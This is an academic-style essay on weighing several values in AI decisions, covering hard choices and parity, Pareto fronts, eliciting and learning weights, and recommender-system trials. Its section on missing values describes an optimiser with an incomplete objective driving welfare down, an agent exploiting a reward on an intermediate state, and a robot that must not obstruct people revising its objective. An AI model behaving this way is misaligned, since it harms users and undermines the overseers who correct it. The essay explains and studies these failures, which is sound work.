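Only the two ends of the range need checking, because each total changes at a constant rate between them. B has the higher total at one end and D at the other, so neither ranks above the other. B+ totals 6.975 and 5.85 at the two ends, so it beats B throughout but still doesn't beat D at 0.7. A larger improvement would change this, since a reminder that scores 9 for autonomy beats D at every weight in the range once its health score is above about 6.4.

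The designer doesn't have to set the ends of the range precisely. Only B and D remain whenever the lower end is between 0.4 and 6/11 and the upper end is between 6/11 and 0.75.

If w can range more widely, from 0.3 to 0.7, no single option beats C at every weight, but C still never comes first. In the jury's terms, every member prefers some other option to C, but they don't all prefer the same one. A designer who wants a compromise could keep C, while one who thinks an option should be at least one member's first choice would drop it.

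Incomplete rankings also create a risk when choices are made in sequence. The assistant could switch from B+ to D, because the two are unranked, and later from D to B for the same reason. Each switch is acceptable on its own, but together they replace a reminder with a worse one. The assistant can avoid this by keeping track of the options it has given up and never switching to one that is worse than any of them.

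### Ignorance or vagueness?

The range might only reflect the designer's ignorance. On this view there is one correct weight, so either B or D is better unless they tie, but the designer doesn't know which. Steps 1 and 3 of the argument would then be unjustified. Wang describes this as a minority view among philosophers and doesn't argue against it.

Chang uses a choice of desserts to argue that two options can resist ranking even when no information is missing. Someone who has tasted a lemon sorbet and an apple pie is the authority on which tastes better to them right now, so they have all the information there is. They may find that neither tastes better, and that adding whipped cream improves the pie but still doesn't make it tastier than the sorbet. The original desserts were therefore not equally tasty, because any improvement to the pie would then have made it the tastier one.

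The example is convincing for desserts, but Chang's extension to weightier choices is less secure, because nobody has the same authority over how much freedom an emotional appeal is worth as they have over their own tastes. Chang replies that people don't need to know that neither option is better, only to be confident enough to act on it, just as someone can be confident enough that the kitchen light is off that they don't go home to check. That would justify the designer in treating B and D as a hard choice, but one of them could still be better.

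Ignorance of the correct weight would also affect the model differently from the absence of one. A designer who thinks every weight from 0.45 to 0.7 is equally likely to be correct can use the average, 0.575. B then totals 6.125 and D totals 6.45, so the assistant makes the emotional appeal. A cautious designer who compares worst cases also chooses D, because its lowest total is 5.7 and B's is 5.5. Wang stresses that robust optimisation, a family of methods for finding options that do well despite uncertainty, assumes that a correct weight exists, whereas Wang's proposal assumes that none does.

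The philosopher John Broome attributes hard choices to vagueness. Laitinen and Sahlgren's *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* uses his example of someone who lines up churches from most to least impressive and compares each with Stonehenge. The first churches are more impressive than Stonehenge and the last are less impressive, but for some in the middle it is indeterminate which is more impressive.

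The same can be done for reminders by comparing D with every reminder that scores 9 for autonomy. At every weight in the designer's range, those with a health score below about 1.7 are worse than D, and those with a score above about 6.4 are better. B's health score is between the two. On this reading, each weight is one acceptable way of making "better" precise. At any given weight, B is better than D, worse than D or equally good, so no other relation is needed.

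Chang objects that if a choice is merely indeterminate, settling it arbitrarily is always rational, yet people who toss a coin to choose a career are making a mistake. She mostly sets the view aside. Her objection isn't decisive, because tossing a coin over B and D might be wrong on the grounds that the user deserves a reason for what happens to them. That would be true whether the choice was vague or hard in some other way.

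### Incomparability or parity?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that some options are incomparable and that people can still choose rationally between them. In his example of a pear and a banana, which Chang discusses, Raz thinks that wanting the pear plays no part in how the two compare but makes it rational to choose the pear. Chang replies that if the want is relevant, it should have counted in the comparison and made the pear better. If it isn't relevant, Chang argues, letting it decide changes what the choice is about.

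Raz could defend his view more simply by saying that choosing an option is rational as long as no alternative is better. Chang thinks this principle applies only when the options stand in some positive relation to each other, but that is close to what Raz denies. The simpler principle seems to be enough for the assistant, because if it picks B or D, it hasn't passed over anything better.

Chang's own explanation is parity. Two options are on a par when they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. She describes comparisons by asking whether the difference in value between two things has a size and whether it favours one of them:

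| Relation | Favours one option? | Has a size above zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

A sharp, refreshing sorbet and a sweet, comforting pie differ in tastiness, but the difference doesn't favour either. Chang thinks options are on a par when they are very different in kind but in the same "neighbourhood" of value overall, like two different essays that both deserve a B. Parity isn't transitive. The pie can be on a par with both this sorbet and a slightly tastier one, but the two sorbets aren't on a par with each other, because one is better.

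It is hard to see how two things could differ in value by some amount without either being better. Chang answers that people find this puzzling because they expect values to behave like weights, which can only be more, less or equal. She sees no reason to expect this, since values have qualities as well as amounts. Her answer allows for parity but doesn't establish it, because a defender of vagueness can accept that sharp and sweet pleasures differ and still say it is indeterminate which is greater.

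A range of weights leaves B and D unranked whether the cause is vagueness, incomparability or parity. But parity could cause a problem earlier in the model, because the autonomy column assumes that, of any two options, one is better for autonomy or they are equal. C interrupts the user repeatedly, while D plays on their guilt once, and someone might consider these losses of freedom on a par. No pair of numbers could then represent that relation. D protects health better than C, but Chang denies that an option must be better overall if it is on a par with another in one respect and better in the rest. If she is right, the designer can't always use dominance to discard options.

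### What do optimising systems miss?

Wang argues that current AI agents can't tell a hard choice from an easy one or from a tie, and calls this the Identification Problem. An agent that maximises a single total ranks every pair of options. An agent that computes a Pareto front doesn't, but the front includes pairs of all three kinds. For example, a shopper might have to choose between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, whether the shopper is indifferent, prefers one or finds the choice hard.

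Wang gives the example of a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated liver transplants in the United States to compare hundreds of allocation rules. One rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. Once somebody has set the penalty, the rule ranks the candidates for each liver automatically, without identifying cases where the choice between two patients is hard. The researchers plotted the rules' effects on deaths, regional differences and transport distance, and left the choice among the undominated rules to policymakers.

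Language models can generate text that calls a choice hard and explains why, but Wang argues that they are predicting text and imitating a decision-maker without weighing options of their own. Measuring how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the options doesn't show that it recognises a hard choice either, because the spread might also be even when the options are equally good or when the system lacks information.

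Wang is right that a single total has this problem, and that a Pareto front on its own does too, but goes too far in concluding that any agent designed as an optimiser must have it. Wang's own remedy is an agent that contains several weighted sums and reports a hard choice when they disagree, which is still optimisation with a rule for comparing the results. Wang presents the remedy as a concept and hasn't tested it.

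### Does a range of weights answer Wang?

Wang derives three difficulties for aligning AI with human values. The first is the "blockage problem". If no precise weights for efficiency and fairness are correct, a designer who has to enter precise weights can't describe human values accurately. A choice can be hard even without disagreement or doubt, since experts could all be certain that it was hard. Wang exempts theories such as pure utilitarianism, which supposedly never produce hard choices. Using a range of weights handles this difficulty well, provided people can agree on roughly where the range ends.

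Wang's "untrustworthiness problem" is that people may distrust an agent that never finds anything hard. If Sartre's student had made up his mind easily, we might have thought there was something wrong with him. But this thought experiment is about a person, and people's reactions to machines could differ. Wang concedes that ordinary software has long made decisions for people without recognising hard choices, and that people have been happy with it. An assistant with a range of weights could at least report that the choice between B and D was hard, but whether users would trust it more is an empirical question.

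The "unreliability problem" is that choice data used for training do not show why people chose as they did. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have found the choice hard and picked arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. Goodman (2021) gives a related example in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. If Alice chooses apple pie over lemon sorbet, standard theory implies that she thinks the pie is at least as good and will tend to choose pie with cream over sorbet. Neither conclusion follows if the pie and the sorbet are on a par.

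A range of weights doesn't solve this, because the designer still has to find out what the range is. Researchers could let people answer that neither option is better, then test that answer by slightly improving one option. Wang doubts this would work on a large scale, since people would have to distinguish a hard choice from indifference and from not knowing.

Using a range of weights also makes the assistant report too many hard choices. A slightly louder reminder than B might score 4.1 for health and 8.9 for autonomy. It would be behind B by 0.01 at one end of the range and ahead by 0.04 at the other, so the assistant would report a hard choice between two nearly identical reminders. With two values and a range of weights, two options can count as equally good only if all their scores are the same. The designer could fix this by having the assistant report a hard choice only when each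 option leads by a large margin at one end of the range. B is ahead of D by 1.05 at one end and behind by 1.7 at the other, so the assistant would still report that choice as hard.

Even an agent that recognised hard choices would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. To resolve a hard choice, in Wang's sense, is to come to prefer one option by deliberating, without learning any new facts. Sartre's student would have made himself a somewhat different person by deciding to fight. An agent can easily pick at random or use a fixed weight, but Wang says, citing expert opinion without trying to prove it, that no known technology lets an agent revise its own objectives as people revise theirs. Some systems adjust their own rewards, but under higher-level rules that people designed.

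It isn't clear whether the assistant should have this ability, and Wang leaves the question open. If the assistant chose between B and D by deciding to care more about health, it would change how much the user's freedom counts without asking the user. Wang lists similar dangers, including goals that drift away from human ones and become harder to track. But some decisions have to be made faster than a person can make them and are too important to settle by coin toss.

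### Handing hard choices to people

Chang thinks that a person facing options on a par can commit to one of them by putting themselves behind some feature of it, such as the intellectual excitement of a career in philosophy. The commitment gives them a new reason to choose that option, which may then be the best one for them. They can also "drift" into an option, choosing it because it is easy or would please their parents, without committing to it. She considers both responses rational but thinks drifting creates no new reason.

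Chang applied this to AI in a February 2025 talk, which Cheng describes in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. She argued that designers wrongly assume one of two options must be better or the two must be equal. She also argued that machines should leave hard choices to people. In her view, predicting what somebody would commit to isn't enough, because the commitment itself changes their values. If an AI assistant acted on a predicted commitment the user never made, its values would diverge from the user's.

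A project at Oxford is trying to build systems that work this way. Chang leads it with the roboticist Nick Hawes, and the team includes the logician Kit Fine, according to *The Parity Model* from Oxford's Faculty of Law. UKRI, a public funding body, is funding the one-year project, which uses simplified "toy" models. In recruitment, the system would flag a hard choice between two candidates and prompt the hiring committee to say which values matter most. The committee's answer would settle the case and change how the system treats later ones. The team is also making a prototype app to help people work through hard choices of their own.

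The Faculty's account includes no test results. A useful test would check whether the system can distinguish options that are on a par from options it has too little information to compare, since a committee should look for more information in the second case.

Goodman draws a more pessimistic conclusion from parity. Machine learning needs an objective expressed as a single number, so he thinks hard choices put a "hard limit" on what AI should decide. For example, he argues that some definitions of fairness are on a par and that only people can commit to one. Wang criticises both Goodman and Chang for not explaining what goes wrong if a machine fails to recognise a hard choice, and points out that a self-driving car can't keep returning control to its driver.

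Waiting for an answer can also be a bad choice. If the assistant waits for somebody to choose between B and D, it says nothing in the meantime, which is option A, and A is worse than B at every weight the designer accepts. Asking the user tonight whether they would like an emotional appeal about their tablet already reminds them of it. The designer would do better to ask the user in advance.

### Can a robot commit?

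Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that commitments can help robots at all. Promises and commitments create reasons because the people who make them have authority over their own lives. A robot has no such authority, so its choice of D gives no one a new reason to favour D.

They also doubt that designers can commit on a robot's behalf, because an assistant programmed always to choose D over B doesn't recognise a hard choice between them. It's true that the assistant doesn't recognise one, but this matters only if the choice is still hard. On Chang's view, a genuine commitment makes one option better, so the assistant would be right to treat the choice as easy.

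Laitinen and Sahlgren next object that programming a commitment creates new hard choices, for instance between D and a slightly improved B (B+). When values are modelled with a range of weights, this happens only if the designer adds weights to the range. Removing weights can never create a hard choice, because an option that was ahead at every weight is still ahead at all those that remain. Suppose the user commits to putting more emphasis on health, and the designer raises the lower end of the range from 0.45 to 0.56. D now beats B at every weight, while D and B+ are still unranked, as they were before. Extending the range up to 0.8, by contrast, would make D and the call to the carer (E) a hard choice. Laitinen and Sahlgren are right, though, that one commitment doesn't settle every later case.

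Their point about authority is stronger. A designer can program a preference, but that doesn't give the designer the authority to decide. They compare this to rigging a voting machine, which pre-empts the voters' choice without being a vote. Users do have the authority, but settings they choose in advance can't cover every hard choice, and a robot that has to contact them each time is less autonomous.

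Laitinen and Sahlgren also argue that parity would make training data far more complex. Whether one option is better than another follows from facts about each option, but they think somebody would have to record parity separately for every pair. This seems too pessimistic if a range of weights is a good enough model. The assistant needs only two totals for each option to work out that B+ is better than B and that neither ranks above or below D. Getting the scores right is harder, and Laitinen and Sahlgren say that this is complicated whichever account of hard choices is correct.

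They end by raising a simpler possibility, that a robot could treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough and flip a coin. That seems fine for choosing between two similar reminders. Wang likewise sees nothing wrong with choosing arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona, but thinks doing so is often unfitting when a choice matters as much as the student's. Deciding whether to use an emotional appeal is closer to the student's choice, since a user who would forgive a badly worded reminder might not forgive being made to feel guilty on the basis of a coin flip.

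## Where do the scores and weights come from?

So far, the single reminder (B)'s health score of 4 has been an invented number. A real designer would have to measure it. They could install the assistant in a hundred homes, count how many users open the pillbox within an hour of each option, and score the option from 0 if nobody does to 10 if everybody does. If 40 users open the box after a single reminder, B scores 4.

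Opening the box is an indicator, something the designer can observe in place of the value itself. But suppose a third of the users who open it after an emotional appeal (D) only want the appeal to stop, and leave the tablet inside. D's health score should then be 6 instead of 9, and reminders every ten minutes (C), which score 6 for health and 5 for autonomy, dominate it. A designer who trusted the indicator would keep D on the Pareto front and might choose it.

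Laufer and colleagues distinguish imprecise measurements from biased ones. A logistics company that assumes its trucks always travel the same distance per gallon is being imprecise, because fuel use also depends on speed and traffic lights. The error matters little if it affects every route equally. PredPol, a program that recommended where police should patrol, had a more serious problem because it learned from historical crime data. Such programs send officers back to neighbourhoods where police recorded crime before, and the new records seem to confirm the recommendation.

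A single score for each action can also miss part of a value. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) gives each action two scores between −1 and 1 on every value, one for doing it and one for not doing it. A rule requiring an action promotes the value if the action is good to do and bad to skip, but a rule permitting it is enough if skipping it isn't bad. For example, calling the carer when the user asks for help might score 1 for doing it and −1 for not doing it, while congratulating the user on taking the tablet might score 0.5 and 0. The two scores distinguish duties from good but optional actions, though someone still has to supply the scores.

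### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

A designer who distrusts the numbers might use only each criterion's ranking of the options. Suppose the third objective is again to get the attention of a user who is hard of hearing. The alarm (F) scores 9 and B scores 5, as before, and D scores 7.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | D | B | F |
| Autonomy | B | F | D |
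| Attention | F | D | B |

If each criterion has one vote, D beats B by two votes to one, B beats F and F beats D. Majority rule therefore produces a cycle and no winner.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules also run into trouble. His theorem concerns people, but the proof works just as well for a finite number of criteria. Suppose there are at least three options, and the designer wants a rule that meets these conditions:

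- It produces a complete and transitive ranking, whatever order each criterion puts the options in.
- If every criterion ranks x above y, the rule does too.
- The rule's ranking of x and y depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.

Any rule that meets all three lets one criterion override the others. Whenever that criterion ranks x above y, so does the rule, regardless of how the others rank them. Lexical priority is an example.

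The third condition is the easiest to give up. A designer could give each option 2 points for every first place and 1 for every second place, which leaves B, D and F tied on 3 points each. But the result then depends on which other options are on the list. If C is added, first place is worth 3 points, second place 2 and third place 1, and the tie breaks in favour of D, which wins with 5 points. B and C tie for third place on attention and split the point, so they finish with 4.5 each, and F has 4.

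Another way to avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that an interval scale for each criterion isn't enough if nothing connects the scales. If the designer can say how large a gain in health is worth a given gain in autonomy, they can use a weighted sum. If they can say whether a health score of 5 is a better level than an autonomy score of 4, they can use maximin. Multiplying the scores requires only that each scale has a meaningful zero and that all scores are above it. Arrow's theorem therefore shows that rankings alone can't provide the weights, but it doesn't show that combining criteria is impossible.

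### Asking people for weights

A weight has no meaning without a scale, so decision analysts ask people to compare specific amounts of each value rather than say how important it is. The designer could describe option B, which scores 4 for health and 9 for autonomy, and ask what health score would make an option that scores only 3 for autonomy equally good. If the user says 8, they would give up 6 points of autonomy for 4 of health. The weight on health, w, then satisfies w/(1 − w) = 6/4, so w is 0.6.

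In swing weighting, the user imagines both values at their worst levels and says which one they would raise to its best level first. If they choose health, that improvement counts as 100, and they rate raising autonomy from its worst level to its best against it. If they answer 80, w is 100/180, or about 0.56, and the assistant makes the emotional appeal. If they answer 85, w falls to about 0.54, and the assistant gives a single reminder instead. Few people could explain why they said 80 instead of 85, so a designer should check how much the answer can change before the assistant's choice changes.

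### Learning weights from behaviour

Researchers can also try to learn scores and weights from examples. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn what a value means separately from how much it counts. The meaning, called the value's "grounding", is a function that scores each option on that value, and a set of weights represents how much each value counts.

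In their example, a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway, even though the city route scores better on efficiency, which matters more to them.

To learn the grounding, a program needs comparisons of pairs of behaviours on one value at a time. Each comparison is a number y between 0 and 1 that reflects how much better one behaviour does:

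y = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a and b are the two behaviours' true scores. Equal scores give 0.5. On health, comparing C with B (6 against 4) gives 0.88, and D with B (9 against 4) gives 0.993. The program looks for scores that reproduce these numbers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a chain of comparisons connects all the behaviours, a perfect fit recovers their true scores up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the choice.

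Few people could answer precisely enough to distinguish a gap of 5 points from a gap of 6, which changes y only from 0.993 to 0.998. The paper suggests that people could rate each behaviour on a simple scale, and the program would calculate y from the ratings. That is much easier, but it assumes that the steps on the scale are equally large.

The program then learns the weights from what an agent does. It adjusts them until a simulated agent with those weights takes each action in each situation about as often as the original agent does. In the experiments, the original agents were also simulated, and the program had their complete policies, whereas an observer of people would have only a sample of their behaviour.

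Some of the agents were firefighters who weighed professional practice against saving lives at any risk. The program recovered their weights to within about 0.002. Others were drivers on a network of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai, who weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the program learned weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

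This happened because fast roads in the simulation also used less fuel, so both sets of weights led to the same routes. When the program compared random pairs of trips, including bad ones, its choices still matched the driver's 95% of the time. But if the city opened a fast road that used a lot of fuel, the learned weights could give the wrong prediction. The tablet example has the same problem, because someone who always chooses B reveals only that their w is between 0.2 and about 0.55.

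### From one person to a society

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to groups. Each agent compares pairs of behaviours and says which does better on each value and which it prefers overall. It can also say that there is no difference. The program uses the answers about single values to learn one grounding for all the agents. It uses the overall preferences to sort the agents into clusters, each with its own weights and policy. The agents keep comparing behaviours that the current policies produce during training, because scores learned from a fixed set of examples may not work for new behaviour.

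The tests used 15 simulated firefighters with five sets of weights. For the simulated car, which had to balance safety, comfort and achievement, they used 28 agents with 14 sets of weights. The table shows how often each method's clusters matched an agent's overall preference between two behaviours held out from training.

| Method | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters learned from fixed examples | 91.5% | 77.1% |
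| Earlier method that keeps asking but doesn't learn clusters | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The new method did best in both tests, though only slightly in the car test. It sorted the car agents into four to six clusters, so many agents shared weights that didn't exactly match their own. This is partly deliberate, since the method favours a few clearly different clusters. A more serious weakness is that the learned scores for comfort agreed with the agents' own comparisons only about 75% of the time, which makes the weight on comfort hard to interpret.

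Both papers assume that people largely agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much weight they give it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in multicultural societies, and that fairness can mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal workload to another. The two kinds of disagreement can lead to the same choice. With w at 0.6, D scores 6.6 and B scores 6. Someone who prefers B may put less weight on health. Or they may use the same weight but give D 1 point for autonomy instead of 3 because it plays on a person's guilt, which lowers D's total to 5.8. Asking separate questions about meaning and overall preference is a good way to tell these reasons apart, but neither paper tested this method on people.

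### Do moral judgements add up?

The simulated agents used weighted sums, but people may not. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a young boy or on the hospital's other needs. They called this a "taboo trade-off" because it sets money against a value that many people treat as sacred. In another version, a "tragic trade-off", the administrator had to choose which of two boys to save.

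People thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time between the boy and the money, even if he finally saved the boy, but they thought better of him for deliberating between two boys. A weighted sum treats both choices in the same way, so it can't explain why people judged deliberation differently in the two cases.

The experiment measured what people condemned in somebody else, so it doesn't prove that their own choices break the additive model. A person outraged by the administrator may still vote for a limited health budget. But the experiment suggests that some users would object to an assistant that compared their health with the cost of a carer's visit, whatever it decided.

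Vijay Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty people about which patient should receive a kidney for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Participants differed in how much they valued each patient characteristic, which an additive model allows. They also reached decisions in different ways, used shortcuts to simplify them, and sometimes changed their minds. A person who compares life expectancy first and considers other facts only to break a tie is using lexical priority, which a weighted sum can't always reproduce.

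*On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), by Kyle Boerstler and colleagues, reports a survey in which people answered the same questions about kidney allocation ten times over two weeks. In controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. A model that gets one answer in ten wrong may therefore be about as accurate as possible. Because people's answers change, a single survey is also a weak basis for precise weights.

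A direct test of additivity is to change a feature that both options share, such as the user's consent in the earlier pharmacist example, and see whether people's choices reverse. A reversal would be inconsistent with any additive model.

### What if a value is missing?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a designer leaves a value out altogether. In its model, a person cares about L quantities, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. All the quantities draw on limited resources, so the robot can't keep increasing some without reducing others.

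Suppose an assistant can keep finding ways to improve the user's health, h, but each takes up some of the user's peace and quiet, q. The most q it can leave is

q = 101 − 2^h

Each extra point of health takes away roughly twice as much quiet as the one before. Suppose the user's true welfare is 10h + q, where h is health and q is quiet, but the designer tells the assistant to maximise only h.

| Health | Peace and quiet | True welfare |
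|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 85 | 125 |
| 6 | 37 | 97 |
| 8 | −155 | −75 |
| 10 | −923 | −823 |

At first, the assistant makes the user better off even though its objective is incomplete. After about 4 points of health, each further gain in health is worth less to the user than the quiet it takes away, but nothing in the assistant's objective makes it stop. A designer who tested it only in the early stages would not see the problem.

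Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for every incomplete objective under two conditions. First, for any level of welfare, the achievable states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing any quantity far enough in either direction must become impossible or make the person worse off. Second, a value missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, a robot that keeps optimising its objective as far as possible will push welfare below any level we choose.

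Both conditions matter. If quiet can't go below 0, health stops at about 6.7 and welfare at about 67, which is worse than the starting point but not catastrophic. If gaining a point of health always meant losing exactly one point of quiet, and the two were equally valuable, the assistant could trade one for the other forever without changing welfare. The theorem also assumes a robot with almost unlimited room to keep optimising. An assistant with six options can still choose the wrong one, but the harm it can do is limited.

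The paper also models a website that ranks content by advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores diversity and the community's well-being. True welfare is the sum of all four quantities, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An equal split gives 5 of each, or 20 in total. If no quantity can be negative, maximising the sum of advertising revenue and engagement quality gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, or about 14.1 in total. In the paper's simulation, welfare rises at first and then falls, whichever two quantities the objective includes.

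One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything its objective leaves out. This works in the model, but a designer who forgot a value will find it hard to tell the robot to protect it. Another is to let a person revise the objective regularly, so that it always covers what currently matters most. This guarantees some improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly relative to the revisions, and doesn't obstruct the person making them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also cites the work in connection with a third approach, limiting how powerfully a system optimises.

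Adding an item to the list can be dangerous too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent should pass through a useful intermediate state on its way to a goal. If the designer gives the intermediate state even a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent earns the most by staying there forever, because a long period with little reward follows reaching the goal. Rewarding the assistant each time the pillbox opens carries a similar risk, since opening the box matters only as a step towards taking the tablet.

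### When "optimal" becomes an excuse

People may leave a value out of a model by mistake or on purpose. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles and so switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The omission was careless if nobody knew about the conditions, but deliberate if somebody did, in which case they may use the calculation to justify a decision they would otherwise have to defend. The mathematics is the same either way, so an investigator needs to find out who built the model and what they knew.

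Readers therefore learn little from being told that an option is "optimal" unless they also know the list of values and the weights. A designer who adjusts the weights after seeing the results should say so. It is misleading to decide first to call the carer, set w to 0.8 to get that answer, and then present the calculation as the reason.

### Whose weights should count?

Objectives often reflect the interests of the people who choose them. In another of Laufer and colleagues' examples, a company's directors are more likely to spend its earnings on dividends if no union representative sits on the board. Including more people helps, but the designer then needs a way to handle their disagreements.

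Suppose the user puts a weight of 0.4 on health, a nurse 0.5 and a doctor 0.7. The average is about 0.53, so the assistant gives a single reminder. The doctor prefers the emotional appeal, and can get it by claiming a weight of 0.9, which raises the average to 0.6. Averaging therefore rewards exaggeration, and it also hides that two of the three prefer the reminder.

If they vote, the reminder wins by two to one, and the doctor can't change that by exaggerating. With only two values and fixed weights, the option preferred by the person with the middle weight always wins a majority vote. With three or more values, there may be no such person. If one voter cares only about health, another only about autonomy and a third only about getting the user's attention, majority votes between B, D and F produce the same cycle as before.

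Publishing the whole Pareto front avoids both problems because it leaves the choice open. The researchers who compared liver allocation rules did this when they left the decision to policymakers. The three advisers would see what each option gives up and which weights favour it. They would learn that they disagree only about B and D, and need not argue about calling the carer. This is the most honest of the three methods and a good first step, but somebody must still decide. If the designer publishes the front and then chooses alone, the others understand the options better but have no more influence over the decision than before.

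The right method also depends on whom the result affects. Only one patient can receive a particular kidney, so a hospital needs a common rule, and a vote or a public body can give that rule some authority. A home assistant, however, can use different weights in every home. The user takes the tablet and hears the appeal, so it is hard to see why a nurse and a doctor should outvote them on how much their own freedom matters. The assistant could learn the user's weights by watching what they do, provided its reminders and appeals haven't changed what they want.

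## How does the model apply to systems that influence people?

A recommender system is a program that chooses which posts, videos or products to show someone. What people see affects what they later want, so a recommender can change the preferences its designer uses to judge it. A chatbot that argues with people or a home assistant that makes emotional appeals can do the same.

Write x for what the system shows or says. A designer could state the problem as

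maximise w₁ × engagement(x) + w₂ × satisfaction(x) + w₃ × wellbeing(x)

subject to deception(x) = 0 and exploitation(x) = 0

Engagement is what users do, such as clicking, commenting or continuing to watch. Satisfaction is what they say they value when asked, and wellbeing is how well their lives go later. The constraints forbid messages that deceive users or exploit a weakness, such as loneliness or a gambling habit.

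Platforms can record engagement continuously, but they get few answers from users about satisfaction and fewer about wellbeing. They therefore rank mainly by engagement and risk the harm that comes from leaving a value out of the objective.

### Engagement or stated preferences?

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a ranking gave users what they said they wanted. They recruited 806 users in the United States and collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the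 differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings vary.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

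Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. So for political tweets, engagement was higher with one feed and stated satisfaction was higher with the other.

The researchers also made each user a feed of the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of about twenty collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained about as much hostility towards that side as the engagement feed did. A feed that satisfies its users may therefore do little to improve relations between them, which neither engagement nor satisfaction measures.

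Users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so tweets often tied on satisfaction. When Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and users saw no more of their own side than in the other feeds. This is lexical priority, which ranks tweets by satisfaction first and uses hostility only to break ties. Hostility still affects the ranking here because ties are common.

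Users might have welcomed more polite tweets from the other side, but the pool had only twenty tweets, and the engagement ranking had chosen about half of them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that stated preferences needn't narrow what people see. The feeds its participants curated had a similar level of content from the other side of the political divide, although they resembled the engagement-maximising feed even less than random feeds did.

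### Feeds built on several objectives

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month trial with 9,386 people around the 2024 US presidential election. A control group kept the platforms' usual rankings, and a browser extension gave everyone else one of five new ones on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. One of these moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting posts down, and another added news from credible sources with varied politics.

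The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, averaged over the five rankings. In the United States, that gap has grown by about 1.5 points every two and a half years. Users spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences.

The researchers tested ten outcomes, so one significant result could be due to chance. But the estimates for all five rankings pointed towards less polarisation, and a separate experiment had a similar result. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to re-rank hostile and antidemocratic posts for 1,256 users of X over ten days. Stray and colleagues put the reduction in polarisation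 in that experiment at 2.1 points.

They conclude that we can't assume every platform is on the Pareto front between what is good for society and what is good for business. The result for X supports this, because the new rankings kept people on the site longer while polarisation fell. However, each participant's feeds changed on all three platforms, so the trial can't show that the changes on X reduced polarisation. If users' experience counts as a third objective, the new rankings taken together don't dominate the old ones, because experience got worse.

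The losses also differed between rankings. Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations and worsened users' experience by 0.068. Moving constructive posts up and insulting ones down reduced polarisation by 0.042 and did not significantly worsen users' experience. A designer who cared about both polarisation and experience would start with the second ranking.

Developers of video platforms report improvements without any trade-off. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that a ranking that learns from satisfaction questionnaires raised both satisfaction and watch time. If so, the earlier ranking was dominated on those two measures. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports further gains from correcting bias in satisfaction data, based on week-long tests in which each group received 5% of a platform's main traffic.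 But it counts watch time, likes and comments as measures of satisfaction, so the gains could simply be gains in engagement. A week is also too short to learn much about later wellbeing.

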